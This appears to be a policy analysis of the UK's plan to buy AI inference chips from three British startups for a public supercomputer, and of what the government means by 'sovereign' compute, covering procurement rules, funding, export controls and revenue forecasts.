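A new chip company can fail because its design does not work, or because the design works and nobody buys it. Data centre operators have good reasons to avoid an unknown supplier. Their software already runs on GPUs, and a startup may not be around to repair its chips in three years. An advance market commitment deals with this second danger in four steps:

1. The buyer sets out what the product must be able to do.
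2. The buyer promises to spend a certain amount on products that can do it.
3. Companies use the promise to raise money and finish their designs.
4. The buyer tests the products and pays for those that pass.

Suppose a company needs £30 million to finish a chip that has a 50% chance of working. A first sale would earn £70 million after production costs, but investors see only a 50% chance of finding a customer if the chip works. Their expected return is a quarter of £70 million, or £17.5 million, so they refuse. If the state guarantees the sale of a working chip, the expected return rises to £35 million, which is more than the £30 million they would invest. If the chip fails, the investors still lose their money and the state pays nothing.

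Economists developed this kind of purchase promise for vaccines. In 2009, Britain, four other countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Any manufacturer whose vaccine met the specification could take part. Manufacturers received $7 a dose at first, and in return had to supply later doses for no more than $3.50.

The government modelled the chip scheme on its vaccine purchases during the Covid pandemic, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. In 2020 ministers ordered doses from named companies before the trials had finished, and paid part of the price up front. The December contracts resemble those orders more than the 2009 vaccine scheme, because officials chose three suppliers before the supercomputer that will use their chips had opened.

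The original terms put the technical risk on the companies. Narayan (2025) told a House of Lords committee in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* that the government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers "once companies reach a high-performance performance benchmark". WiredGov's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”* explained that the promise was also subject to due diligence because the government had not tried such a scheme for AI hardware before.

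If no chip qualified under those terms, the government would keep its money. Its new supercomputer could still open, because £350 million of the budget pays for conventional hardware and the data centre. But it would lack the inference hardware that is supposed to distinguish it, and officials would have to wait, lower the standard or buy from an established company. The government does not appear to have published a rule for choosing among these options, so officials could be tempted to accept a disappointing chip to avoid the embarrassment of an incomplete machine.

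### A test without a published score

In June 2026 the government raised the commitment to £150 million and specified "novel, high-performance inference chips". It does not appear to have published a required speed, a limit on power use or the tender documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many companies bid, how officials scored them or whether the government will pay anything before delivery. If the contracts include early payments, the government has taken on some of the technical risk that an advance market commitment normally leaves with the seller.

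A good test would run the same models on every system, require the same quality of answers, and measure the speed for each user, the total output and the electricity used by the whole server. Speed alone would be a poor test because a system can answer one person very quickly but handle few people at once, or serve thousands slowly. The quality requirement matters because a system can save electricity by calculating less precisely, which may make its answers worse.

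Officials also have to allow for improvements in competing chips. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a design that beats the best GPU of 2026 could be behind by the time the supercomputer opens in early 2028. A benchmark that rose with the market would protect taxpayers, but companies would have to design chips to a standard they could not know in advance. This was less of a problem for vaccine buyers, because a good vaccine stays useful for longer than 18 months.

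### The December contracts

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the contracts on a Sunday and published its notice the next morning. The contracts had been promised for the summer, so they were at least ten weeks late, even counting summer as ending in late September. The department gave no reason for the delay.

The government also did not announce how the money was divided, how many chips it had ordered or when they would arrive. The three companies' designs are so different that there is little reason to expect an equal split, which would give each company about £49 million.

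Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, including everything needed to run the chips. At that price, £146.8 million would buy about 3,600 GPUs, two-thirds as many as Isambard-AI has. To be good value purely as computing, the new systems would have to run models better than the GPUs that the same money could buy in 2028. The government is also paying to help British companies prove their products, so it may accept somewhat less computing.

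The schedule leaves little time to fix mistakes. If "early 2028" means by the end of March, the companies have less than 16 months from the announcement. A factory usually needs several months to make the first chips from a finished design, and engineers then have to test them, build them into servers and adapt the software. If they find a serious fault in the chip, they may have to correct the design and send it back to the factory. A company that had not finished its design by December would probably have time for one such correction at most.

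### Three ways to run a model

All three companies are trying to improve on GPUs at inference, where speed is often limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic. For example, to produce each token of an answer, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. Nvidia's H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak speed.

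With a single user, the H100's calculating circuits would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators get round this by answering many users at once, so each reading of the model serves all of them. The chip does more useful work, but each user may wait longer.

Fractile's design does the calculations inside the memory or right beside it, so the model's numbers hardly have to move. But very fast memory takes up a lot of space on a chip, so a large model may have to be spread over many chips. The connections between them can then become the new bottleneck. The Cabinet Office says Fractile also designs the software and does its own research on AI models. This should help it fit the models to the hardware.

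OLIX is developing several inference chips, each for a different part of the model's work. The Cabinet Office compares them to a factory production line, but does not say which chip does what. Inference has at least two distinct stages. The model first processes the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which takes fast memory. A chip specialised for one stage could do it better than a GPU, which has to handle both. However, OLIX has to finish several chips instead of one, and the slowest would limit the speed of the whole system.

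Lumai, which began at the University of Oxford, makes processors that calculate with light. In a typical optical processor, the brightness of each beam represents a number in the user's data. The beam passes through a point on a panel, and the fraction of light let through represents a number in the model. If a beam of brightness 4 passes through a point that lets through half the light, it comes out at 2. A beam of brightness 6 comes out at 1.5 if the point lets through a quarter. If both beams then fall on the same detector, it measures 3.5, the sum of the two multiplications. AI models consist largely of sums like this, and an optical processor can do many of them at once.

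The light beams use little energy, but electronic circuits have to turn the data into light and the results back into digital numbers. They also have to store the model and do the calculations that are hard to do with light. Small errors in brightness cause errors in the answer. A fair test of Lumai would therefore have to cover the complete server.

Lumai has the clearest public evidence of a working system. The government chose Lumai's Iris servers for AIRR, and ARIA, the public research agency, is installing Lumai's technology in the Scaling Inference Lab, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. Tech.eu's *UK backs quantum computing with £140 million in push to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) notes that the AIRR contract brings optical computing into public AI infrastructure, and the ARIA project does the same. But a server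 that works in a test laboratory may still be far from ready to run reliably for hundreds of researchers.

Fractile and OLIX do not appear to have put a chip on general sale. OLIX was two years old when it won its contract. Narayan, the AI minister, said the purchases would help all three companies get "their ideas out of the lab", which suggests the government does not regard any of them as an established manufacturer.

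### Who will use the chips

Researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies will be able to use the new supercomputer free of charge, as with the rest of AIRR. DSIT says the government will decide who gets time on it, although another organisation will run the site. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, named the AI Security Institute as one of the public bodies that would benefit. The Institute needs a lot of inference because testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it many questions and long tasks.

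For startups, the new chips will be most useful in research that involves running a model many times, such as testing AI agents or generating synthetic training data. They will also help with reinforcement learning, because producing the attempts the model learns from is a form of inference. The inference chips will not replace GPUs for ordinary training runs, and AIRR's current rules do not let companies use public machines to serve their customers.

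Users will also need their software to work on unfamiliar hardware. DSIT plans software that will coordinate the different chips, so that researchers do not have to divide up the work themselves. Callosum, which Sovereign AI has invested in, makes this kind of software. The UK government's hardware plan links Callosum's work to the next AIRR supercomputer, but the government does not appear to have announced a contract with the company for it.

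The machine's host will have to deal with three new suppliers at once. DSIT therefore asked potential hosts how they would install and test the chips, and what experience they had of solving technical problems with suppliers. The government does not appear to have named a host yet, and the companies cannot finalise details such as cooling and cabling until it does.

### The next £250 million

The government plans to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware for the second part of the supercomputer, due in 2029–30. According to the June press release, reprinted by IFA Magazine, this money would buy chips "as the most promising technologies mature". The government calls the purchase a "procurement" and does not describe it as another advance commitment, so it may buy products already on sale.

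Making the smaller purchase first is sensible because, if the first chips start running in early 2028, officials will have some results before they spend the larger sum. They could then order more of a design that worked well, or try another company. If the first purchase were long delayed, they would have to choose with little evidence or postpone the second.

The three winners will have an advantage, because their hardware will already work with the rest of the machine. The government has not said that it will reserve any of the money for them, or that it will bar a company from bidding again if its first chips disappoint. It does not appear to have published a start date or a performance standard for this purchase.

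The second purchase may also be open to companies that make equipment other than AI processors. One candidate is Oriole Networks, which spun out of University College London in 2023 and uses light to carry data between chips. Faster connections could help any system that spreads a model over many chips. According to the UK government's hardware plan, Oriole has moved from research to production, is testing its technology with AMD and expects a wider launch in 2027. That would be in time for the second part of the supercomputer. But the government has described the £250 million as money for both "specialised chips" and "specialised hardware", and networking equipment clearly fits only the second description.

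### Can the state favour British suppliers?

In an ordinary tender of this size, the government could not restrict the contracts to British companies. The Procurement Act 2023 forbids public bodies from discriminating against suppliers from countries that have a relevant trade agreement with the UK. One such agreement is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. American companies such as Cerebras and d-Matrix, which also make specialised inference hardware, could therefore bid in such a tender.

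The official wording became more careful as the purchase approached. In November 2025 Narayan wrote that the commitment would give "UK start-ups" a competitive edge. By June the government was offering an opportunity to AI hardware companies in general, "including the strong pipeline of UK firms". The press release said British firms were "well placed to compete", which implies that other companies could too. But Sifted reported that the £150 million would buy chips from "startups and British companies". After British firms won all three contracts, Reynolds, the business secretary, openly described the scheme as "buying from UK companies".

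This result does not prove that officials discriminated. The government is allowed to decide what it needs, and it asked for new kinds of inference chip, a field in which Britain has several strong companies. But it cannot write a specification simply to keep foreign suppliers out. The trade agreement also prohibits "offsets", meaning conditions that favour local investment or domestic content. The government can legitimately announce the 450 British jobs it expects from the contracts, but it could have faced a legal problem if officials had given bidders extra marks for creating jobs in Britain.

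The normal rules have exceptions, including one that gives public bodies more freedom when they pay for research and development. The government does not appear to have said whether it used an exception. In a Find Tender notice for the *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the buyer used the research and development exemption to pay for the development of better teaching software, but said it would have to buy the finished tools separately. The same reasoning suggests that the exemption could cover work on a new chip but not the delivery of working servers to a supercomputer.

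Another rule lets public bodies award a contract without competition if it is for a prototype or for new goods developed at their request. This rule would fit a chip designed specially for AIRR better than one a company was already developing for the world market.

The broadest exception is for national security. UKRI used it for the new supercomputer in Edinburgh, abandoning the tender it had planned under the Act on the grounds that paragraph 25 of Schedule 2 exempted the contract. The government could make a similar argument for AIRR, since the AI Security Institute will use the machine. That argument would be harder to defend if the main purpose were to create jobs or help British companies export.

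Sovereign AI can support domestic companies more simply, because only UK-registered firms can win its research contracts. It says one of the four problems it wants them to solve is making public computing more efficient, including by "trialling and deploying novel hardware" for AIRR. A young chip company could therefore get paid for a trial through these contracts and compete for a larger order later.

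### Help before and after the first order

The Scaling Inference Lab, the testbed that CommonAI runs with ARIA funding, is meant to help companies before they are ready to sell to a customer like AIRR. The government hopes these companies will also use the lab to show their systems to hyperscalers and leading AI developers, whose orders could be far larger than the government's.

An independent laboratory would also be a good place to test chips for the advance market commitment. The government has said that Sovereign AI will work with the lab to find technologies suitable for AIRR, but it has not said that a company must pass the lab's tests to get paid. Publishing the lab's results would help other buyers judge the chips and make it harder for officials to quietly accept a weak product.

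The hardware plan also includes help with manufacturing. The government will refocus an existing technology centre, the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, on AI hardware, and the UK Semiconductor Centre will build a network of factories that British designers can use. This should help small companies get their first chips made, though it does not guarantee them production slots at the most advanced factories, which are abroad.

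After a successful trial, a company needs a way to make larger sales. The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, the government's plan to buy cloud computing for public bodies, could provide one. But a hospital or tax office that rents cloud computing does not usually choose the chips, so a company like Fractile would have to persuade a cloud provider to install its hardware, unless the government required providers to supply new chips. The hardware plan contains no such requirement.

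Defence may be a better market for some British designers. The government noted in the plan that certain military systems need hardware under national control, which gives domestic suppliers an advantage. It also offered help with export licences and said it was exploring loans to help data centres install British hardware, but it attached no purchase target to any of this.

The Playground Global fund is meant to supply money for growth. The British Business Bank has offered it up to £150 million, which would be the bank's largest investment in any fund. Playground is opening an office in Britain, its first outside the United States. If the fund follows the usual model, Playground will choose which companies to invest in.

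Playground could have a conflict of interest, because its partner Pat Gelsinger announced in January 2025 that he had invested in Fractile. The bank should make sure that somebody else decides on any investment in Fractile or its competitors, but it doesn't need to exclude him from the fund.

### Do rich startups need a state customer?

Sovereign AI had already invested in two of the three companies when they won their contracts. Both had also raised large sums from private investors.

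| Company | Recent fundraising | Sovereign AI a shareholder? |
|---|---|---|
| Fractile | £165 million in May 2026, then more than £500 million in November | Yes, since November 2026 |
| OLIX | $220 million (about £160 million) early in 2026, then a nine-figure sum in July | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Lumai | Just over $10 million (about £8 million) in early 2025 | No investment announced |

Goodwin put Fractile's November round at $720 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). The government has not said how much of that came from Sovereign AI or the British Business Bank. Before the announcement, the Telegraph reported that Sovereign AI was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*.

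That is hard to believe. Even £200 million would have used two-fifths of Sovereign AI's budget and bought about 4% of Fractile. The fund normally invests no more than £10 million in a company, so the newspaper may have confused the fund's contribution with the size of the whole round. Only the government or Fractile can confirm how much the fund invested.

Fractile does not need the AIRR contract for the money, because an average contract of £49 million would be about 7% of what it raised in 2026. Investors backed the company without waiting for the contract, although some may have expected it to win one. OLIX is in a similar position, since an average contract would be worth less than a third of its first 2026 funding round.

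But chip startups need customers as well as investors. Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips, raised about $700 million and reached a valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020. It reported revenue of only $2.7 million for 2022, and SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. Graphcore could make the chips, but too few large buyers wanted to change their software to use them. An installation at AIRR could help Fractile or OLIX avoid that problem, because potential customers could see the hardware running real research.

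But such a demonstration need not cost tens of millions of pounds. The government could buy a smaller system from a well-funded company, or require the company to pay for part of the installation. The government asks startups seeking cloud credits what difference public support would make, but it does not appear to have published a similar test for the chip contracts, which involve much larger sums.

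The case for helping Lumai is stronger. An average contract would be about six times its 2025 fundraising round, and cautious customers may avoid optical computing because it is less familiar. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) welcomed the original commitment as a "significant signal of intent". Lumai had an obvious interest in the scheme, but a company its size probably needs someone to place the first large order.

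Ministers also wanted the purchases to stop chip companies from leaving for the United States, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*. A contract gives a company some reason to keep engineers near the supercomputer. But the government has not announced that it will require the winners to keep their headquarters or design teams in Britain after they deliver the chips.

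The government also needs to keep its roles as customer and shareholder separate. It now has both roles at Fractile and OLIX, so a generous contract could increase the value of its own shares. Less than four weeks passed between the announcements of its investment in Fractile and of the chip contract. There is no public evidence that one decision influenced the other, but the government does not appear to have explained how it kept the teams behind them apart. If it paid more than the chips were worth, the excess could also count as a subsidy. That is hard to check because the chips have no market price and the contract prices are secret.

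## What does the government mean by "sovereign" compute?

The government calls computing "sovereign" when Britain can rely on access to it and has some bargaining power over the countries and companies that supply it. The term does not mean that Britain should make everything itself. No official document specifies how much control is enough, so nobody can check whether the strategy has secured enough. Ministers' clearest requirement is that the machines should be in the UK. AIRR's two supercomputers meet this requirement, but American companies supplied both, with chips made in Taiwan.

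### What ministers have said

An early definition dates from 19 June 2025, when Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, told Parliament that sovereign AI was the UK's ability to "access, influence or control" critical capabilities. The word "or" makes this very easy to satisfy, because anyone with an account at an American cloud company has access. Lord Leong, who spoke for DSIT in the Lords, later wrote of the ability to "access, influence and, where necessary," control. That is a little stricter, but it leaves open when control becomes necessary. (His letter carries the date January 2025, but it describes the Sovereign AI Unit as a year old, so he almost certainly wrote it in January 2026.)

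The UK government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 describes sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", for example to direct computing to national priorities and protect sensitive data, rather than "isolation or self-sufficiency". It says AIRR and the AI Growth Zones (sites for very large private data centres) should provide capacity that is physically in the UK and fits national goals, "not just capacity rented from abroad".

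A few paragraphs later, the government described a much more ambitious ideal, in which a growth zone would one day run entirely on UK-designed chips, systems and software and so demonstrate "what sovereign capability truly looks like". Britain has no compute that meets that standard.

DSIT's *Compute evidence annex* (2025), published to support the roadmap, said that healthcare, energy, defence and public services need "complete sovereignty" because their data is sensitive. Its examples include Congenica, which analysed genetic data for the NHS entirely within the UK. Here "complete" seems to refer to where the data goes rather than where the hardware is made, since the NHS has no British-made alternative to foreign processors.

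In December 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a definition, an assessment of the UK's current position and a way to measure progress. Kendall (2025) replied that sovereign capability was about ensuring Britain "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI", and listed spending programmes. The reply contained no assessment and no measure of progress, although Kendall gave measures for other goals in the same letter, such as the number of life sciences companies in the FTSE 350 share index.

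The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked again in March 2026 how the government defines sovereignty. Narayan (2026) called the subject "complex and multifaceted" and answered with another list of programmes.

Kendall came closer to an answer on 28 April, in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026) defines sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in the areas that matter most to the country. The aim is to gain control and leverage, the latter by making Britain an "indispensable partner" in the world's technology industry. Kendall also promised that Britain would keep using the best technology available and welcoming foreign investment.

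In May, Sovereign AI summed up the same idea as building a "sovereign edge" in a few fields instead of a "sovereign wall" around all of them. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* uses the word "sovereign" only in the fund's name, but its home page uses the word more loosely, describing free time on the public supercomputers as "Sovereign Compute". In that usage, time on American chips in Bristol counts as sovereign because the British state lends it.

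The hardware plan of 8 June follows Kendall's speech closely. The government said it would not "seek to replicate every part of global supply chains" and would keep working with established global suppliers. It wanted strength and "strategic leverage" in the most critical areas, including chip design and photonics (technology that uses light to carry or process data). But Kendall's foreword presented the plan as an alternative to remaining "dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere", which is hard to reconcile with buying the main part of the new supercomputer from established suppliers.

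Starmer said the same day that the government was "making sure we are sovereign", without explaining what this involved. Also on 8 June, Narayan answered a written question about how far the UK's sovereign AI capability relied on overseas-owned computing providers. Narayan said the government chose suppliers on value for money, security and performance "rather than the nationality of suppliers", but did not specify the extent of the reliance.

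A month later Kendall told the Commons committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. That was more specific than the plan, but Kendall left office less than two weeks later. Burnham's government does not appear to have published a definition of its own.

### Can anyone test the definition?

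The roadmap's requirement that capacity be in the UK is testable but weak. A data centre in Britain would meet it even if an American company owned it, ran it and used all of it for its own customers. The roadmap also requires capacity to be "strategically aligned" with national goals, and whether it is depends entirely on what ministers decide those goals are.

The goal of "reducing over-dependencies" would be testable if the government said which dependencies it meant and how much was too much. AIRR would be an easy place to start. If Zenith has the 576 chips listed in the supercomputer rankings, Nvidia provides about four-fifths of AIRR's computing power for training, and AMD provides the rest. Both companies are American, so buying more from AMD would reduce AIRR's reliance on Nvidia but not on the United States.

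In a Commons debate on 10 March, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley suggested a stricter test, under which sovereign technology would be "something that a foreign power could not switch off" (Hansard, 2026). He cited the International Criminal Court's Microsoft systems as an example. The court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions, although Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court. The government has not adopted Wrigley's test.

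Parliamentary committees have complained all year about the lack of a definition. In March, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found "no agreed, written definition" of sovereignty across government, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK lacks clear plan for sovereign capabilities, MPs warn*. The committee also noted that DSIT had declined to put forward a minister for its inquiry.

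Ministers refused to list the UK's sovereign capabilities or define their ambitions on the grounds that doing so would harm national security, according to *Tech sovereignty*, the law firm Pinsent Masons' account of the Commons committee's July report. The committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China but was leaving British technology companies "in the dark".

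A list of the technologies whose loss would harm Britain most would be useful to a hostile state. But the government could publish its criteria without publishing the list, just as it publishes the criteria for blocking company takeovers without revealing its intelligence about each buyer.

The previous Conservative government's "own-collaborate-access" framework sorted technologies by whether Britain should have its own, develop them with allies or just make sure it could get them (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). The hardware plan does not use these categories, but it fits them quite well. Britain would own the design of some inference chips, collaborate on manufacturing and have access to other countries' training chips. Companies would have learned much more from these categories than from the word "sovereign".

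### Seven meanings, checked against the machines

People use "sovereign" for at least seven properties of a computing system, and a system can have some without the others. For example, a machine and the company using it can be from different countries, as when a UK-owned startup rents chips in Norway, or if a US-owned company were to train a model on Britain's Isambard-AI.

| Meaning of "sovereign" | Isambard-AI | Zenith | Cloud pilot | New AIRR supercomputer |
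|---|---|---|---|---|
| On UK soil | Yes, Bristol | Yes, Cambridge | Not published | Yes, but no site announced |
| Publicly owned | Publicly funded, held by a university | Publicly funded, held by a university | No, rented | Publicly funded, ownership not settled |
| UK operator | University of Bristol | University of Cambridge | Commercial providers, not named publicly | Not yet announced |
| Free from foreign legal orders | Partly | Partly | Depends on the provider | Partly, at best |
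| UK-designed chips | No, except for Arm technology in the processors | No | Very unlikely | Some, from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai |
| UK-made chips | No | No | No | Very unlikely for the main processors |
| UK-owned users only | No | No | No | No such rule announced |

The existing supercomputers do well on the first three tests. Universities are legally independent of the state, but public money paid for these machines and public bodies decide who gets AIRR time on them.

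The cloud pilot is the weakest example of sovereign compute. The government does not appear to have said whether the providers' data centres had to be in Britain. If a startup spent its credits on American chips in an American company's data centre abroad, the pilot would fail every test in the table. The credits would still be useful public support, which is a good reason not to call all such support sovereign compute.

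Either the state or a private partner could end up owning and operating the new supercomputer. In the roadmap, the government was open to private partners designing, building and "potentially operat[ing]" AIRR machines, provided the state kept "strategic control", a term it did not define. At a minimum, the contract would have to let the state choose the users, inspect the system's security and take over the machine if the operator failed or was sold.

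The last row reflects the eligibility rules, which do not consider who owns a company. That may be sensible, but "sovereign" therefore refers to who provides the computing time and implies little about the company that uses it.

### What a foreign government could do

A foreign government could interfere with British computing by demanding data, ordering a company to stop serving a customer or restricting the export of hardware. The machines in the table are exposed to these threats to different degrees.

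Most of the argument about data concerns the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It lets US authorities use a warrant or other legal order to obtain data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the server is in Britain. The House of Lords Library quotes Civo, a British cloud company, as saying that providers have no legal duty to tell their customers about a request.

The government is less worried. Narayan told Onwurah in April that officials had assessed the CLOUD Act before approving certain transfers of personal data to the United States, and that they continued to monitor American law. Britain also benefits from the Act, because an agreement in force since 2022 lets British investigators request data directly from American companies.

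AIRR's supercomputers are fairly well protected against this kind of order. The universities of Bristol and Cambridge are not American companies, and the firms that sold them the hardware would not normally control the researchers' files. A startup using cloud credits would have to check who its provider is.

However, Narayan's answer addresses privacy but not the risk that a service might stop. PoliticsHome reports that Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir have repeatedly assured the UK that they are separate from the US government. Even if these assurances are sincere, both companies must still obey US law.

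Whether Britain owns or rents the machine matters a great deal here. A cloud provider could close an account the same day its government ordered it to. The US government could not shut down Isambard-AI that way, and the machine would keep running on the chips it has. But the US could stop sales of spare parts, software updates and newer chips, which would gradually make the machine less reliable and more out of date. Isambard-AI would pass Wrigley's test for perhaps a year or two and then start to fail it.

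Ownership therefore gives the state time, which it would have to use to find another supplier. This is why the British chip purchases matter to the argument.

### British chips from foreign factories

The three British chip contracts account for about a fifth of the new supercomputer's budget. If British companies also won all of the later £250 million purchase, their share would rise to just over half. Established suppliers would still provide the general-purpose chips.

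The hardware plan would help UK chip designers use advanced factories abroad and does not propose building an equivalent in Britain, so chips designed in the UK could still be made abroad. The UK has large semiconductor factories, but the two owners the plan names, Seagate and Vishay Intertechnology, are multinationals, and neither makes advanced AI processors in the UK.

The dependence starts with chip design. Engineers use specialised software that comes mostly from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from a business owned by the German company Siemens. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of this software to China, then lifted the restrictions about six weeks later. American export rules can also cover chips made outside the United States if the factory uses American technology. Washington is very unlikely to treat Britain as it treats China, but its export rules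 could still apply to a chip designed in Britain.

British design does remove one dependence. If the company is in London or Bristol, the people who can repair the chip, change it and decide who gets the next batch are there too, and the government can negotiate with them under British law. That benefit could disappear if a foreign company bought the designer, as SoftBank of Japan did with Graphcore.

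Whether Arm counts as sovereign depends on whether the test is where its engineers work or who owns its shares. Arm is based in Cambridge, and the plan describes it as the UK's most valuable company. Isambard-AI's main processors use Arm's designs, so the machine contains important British technology. But SoftBank owns most of Arm, and the company's shares trade in New York.

### AMD and Nebius

Two foreign companies announced planned investments alongside the strategy totalling more than three times the £1.1 billion in the government's hardware plan. AMD planned to invest up to £2 billion in Britain, and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, about £1.7 billion. Starmer named AMD in his speech as one of the companies "doubling down on Britain".

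Investments like these make Britain more sovereign by the roadmap's test of location, because they bring computing or technical staff into the country. They also give customers more choice, since AMD is Nvidia's main rival in AI chips and Nebius offers an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

They change little by most of the other tests. AMD is American, and its most advanced chips come largely from the same Taiwanese manufacturer as Nvidia's, so a buyer who switches between the two is still exposed to American export controls and to any disruption in Taiwan. Nebius is Dutch, but it rents out mainly Nvidia hardware, and American authorities can put pressure on it because it has data centres and a stock market listing in the United States.

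A data centre in Britain does not have to serve British companies. In 2025 Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with computing worth at least $17.4 billion from a site in New Jersey. If a large foreign customer made a similar offer for Nebius's British capacity, British startups might not get any. The state can set aside hours for startups on AIRR, but it has no such right over private machines unless it negotiates one.

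Foreign investment can still give Britain some leverage. A company with billions of pounds of equipment and hundreds of engineers in the country has something to lose in a dispute, and it may lobby its own government against restrictions. But the investor gains leverage too. AMD already supplies Zenith, and ministers who want its investment may find it harder to bargain over the price of its chips or to favour a British competitor. AMD has also promised only "up to" £2 billion, so it could invest much less without breaking its promise.

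### The argument over the word

Critics such as Mark Boost, the chief executive of Civo, say the sovereign label hides how much Britain relies on American technology. Boost called for an end to over-reliance on "sovereign-washed" cloud providers in *Rogue AI is a wake-up call for UK digital sovereignty* (2026), and argued in *Why Westminster must treat compute as critical national infrastructure* (2026) that investment policy was leaving the country vulnerable.

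Boost has a commercial interest, because Civo is a British company that competes with the large American cloud providers and would gain customers if the government decided that only British providers were sovereign. He is still right that a local data centre does not change who controls the provider. But Civo also rents out Nvidia chips, so it would fail the tests for design and manufacture, as its American competitors do.

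UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, warned in October that Britain risked becoming a "vassal state". It called the government's approach too fragmented and wanted a unified plan in the autumn budget, according to Woollacott (2026) in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. UKAI's members could expect to benefit from such a plan.

Researchers with less commercial interest have reached a similar conclusion. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, asked whether the government's approach let the UK make its own strategic choices about AI, and answered "not yet". The university runs Zenith, so it isn't completely disinterested either. The brief also came out seven months before the hardware plan, which addressed part of the problem by giving British chip designers a possible customer.

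The government's reply is that Britain needs to control only a few parts that other countries cannot do without. Britain could then use these to bargain if an ally restricted something it needed. Cawley (2026), in *Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls*, reported a related argument that most Britons now see dependence on foreign technology as a national security issue, but that the answer is to have more suppliers to choose from, not to go it alone. Full self-sufficiency would be a poor goal for Britain, since even the United States depends on Taiwan for its best AI chips.

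The Netherlands is the best example of what control over one essential part can achieve. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every leading chip manufacturer needs it. This gives the Dutch government influence in negotiations, but not enough to decide the outcome alone. ASML's position has also made the country a target for pressure, and the government restricted the company's sales to China after the United States pushed it to.

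Britain's closest equivalent is Arm. In 2022 it reportedly decided not to offer its most advanced server designs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, because it did not expect to get American or British export licences. British controls can therefore affect who gets important technology, even though Arm's owner is Japanese. Using these controls against the United States would be much harder, since Arm earns a lot of its money from American customers and any retaliation would hurt Britain.

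The July report by MPs casts more doubt on whether alliances will protect Britain. The US government had just imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from offering its latest models to non-US citizens. The committee said this exposed "shortcomings" in an approach that relies partly on partnerships. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) concluded that Britain could not rely on its allies and should build more of the technology itself.

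Britain had not yet built the kind of leverage that Kendall described, so this one case does not prove that leverage never works. None of the three British chip companies had a product that American AI developers depended on, and a single public order will not give them one. To give Britain that leverage, they would have to sell to the largest AI companies, become difficult to replace and remain within reach of British law. The hardware plan offers help with sales through its testing laboratory and export support, but it contains no condition that would keep the companies within reach of British law.

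## Do the government's reasons for sovereign compute hold up?

Some of the government's reasons hold up, but in a weaker form than ministers have claimed. The government's own industry study does not support its $50 billion growth figure. The case for the state to act as an early customer is good for small chip companies but poor for rich ones. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut Britain off from the best AI models overnight, but British supercomputers would not have restored access to them.

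### Where the $50 billion comes from

In its June press release, the UK government said that the world market for AI chips should reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. A 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs.

Officials named no source for the forecast. In its hardware plan, published the same day, the government instead gave $1 trillion as the value of the entire semiconductor industry by 2030. Both statements could be true if AI chips alone reach that size a few years later. The plan puts the AI chip industry's growth at 30% a year. Nvidia, the largest company in the industry, had revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, and at that rate it would pass $1 trillion in just under six years. The forecast is therefore plausible, provided AI companies keep increasing their spending at that pace.

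The 5% is much harder to defend. Nobody appears to have published Britain's current share of the AI chip market, but the sector study that the government released with the plan found 297 British semiconductor firms with combined revenue of £10.6 billion in 2024/25, from all kinds of chips. Its projection for 2030 is about £14 billion on current trends, or about £17 billion if growth is high. Fifty billion dollars is about £36 billion, more than twice the higher projection, though for a slightly later date. Arm, the best-known British chip company, had revenue of about $4 billion in the year to March 2025, about a twelfth of the $50 billion, and much of it came from phones.

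Reaching £36 billion in revenue would also take more staff. The sector employs 16,350 people and would need roughly 55,000 at the same revenue per head, which fits the promise of "tens of thousands" of jobs. But the government already expects the sector to be 10,400 workers short by 2030 if it grows at only 7% a year.

Much of the revenue would then leave the country. If a British designer kept half of its revenue after paying to have its chips made, $25 billion of every $50 billion in sales would go to factories, memory makers and packaging firms, nearly all of them abroad. The other half would pay engineers, some of them outside Britain, and any profit would belong to shareholders, many of them foreign. Arm's licensing business avoids most of the production costs, but it earns only a small royalty on each chip other companies sell. Arm has now started producing its own chips, which should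 raise both its revenue per chip and its costs.

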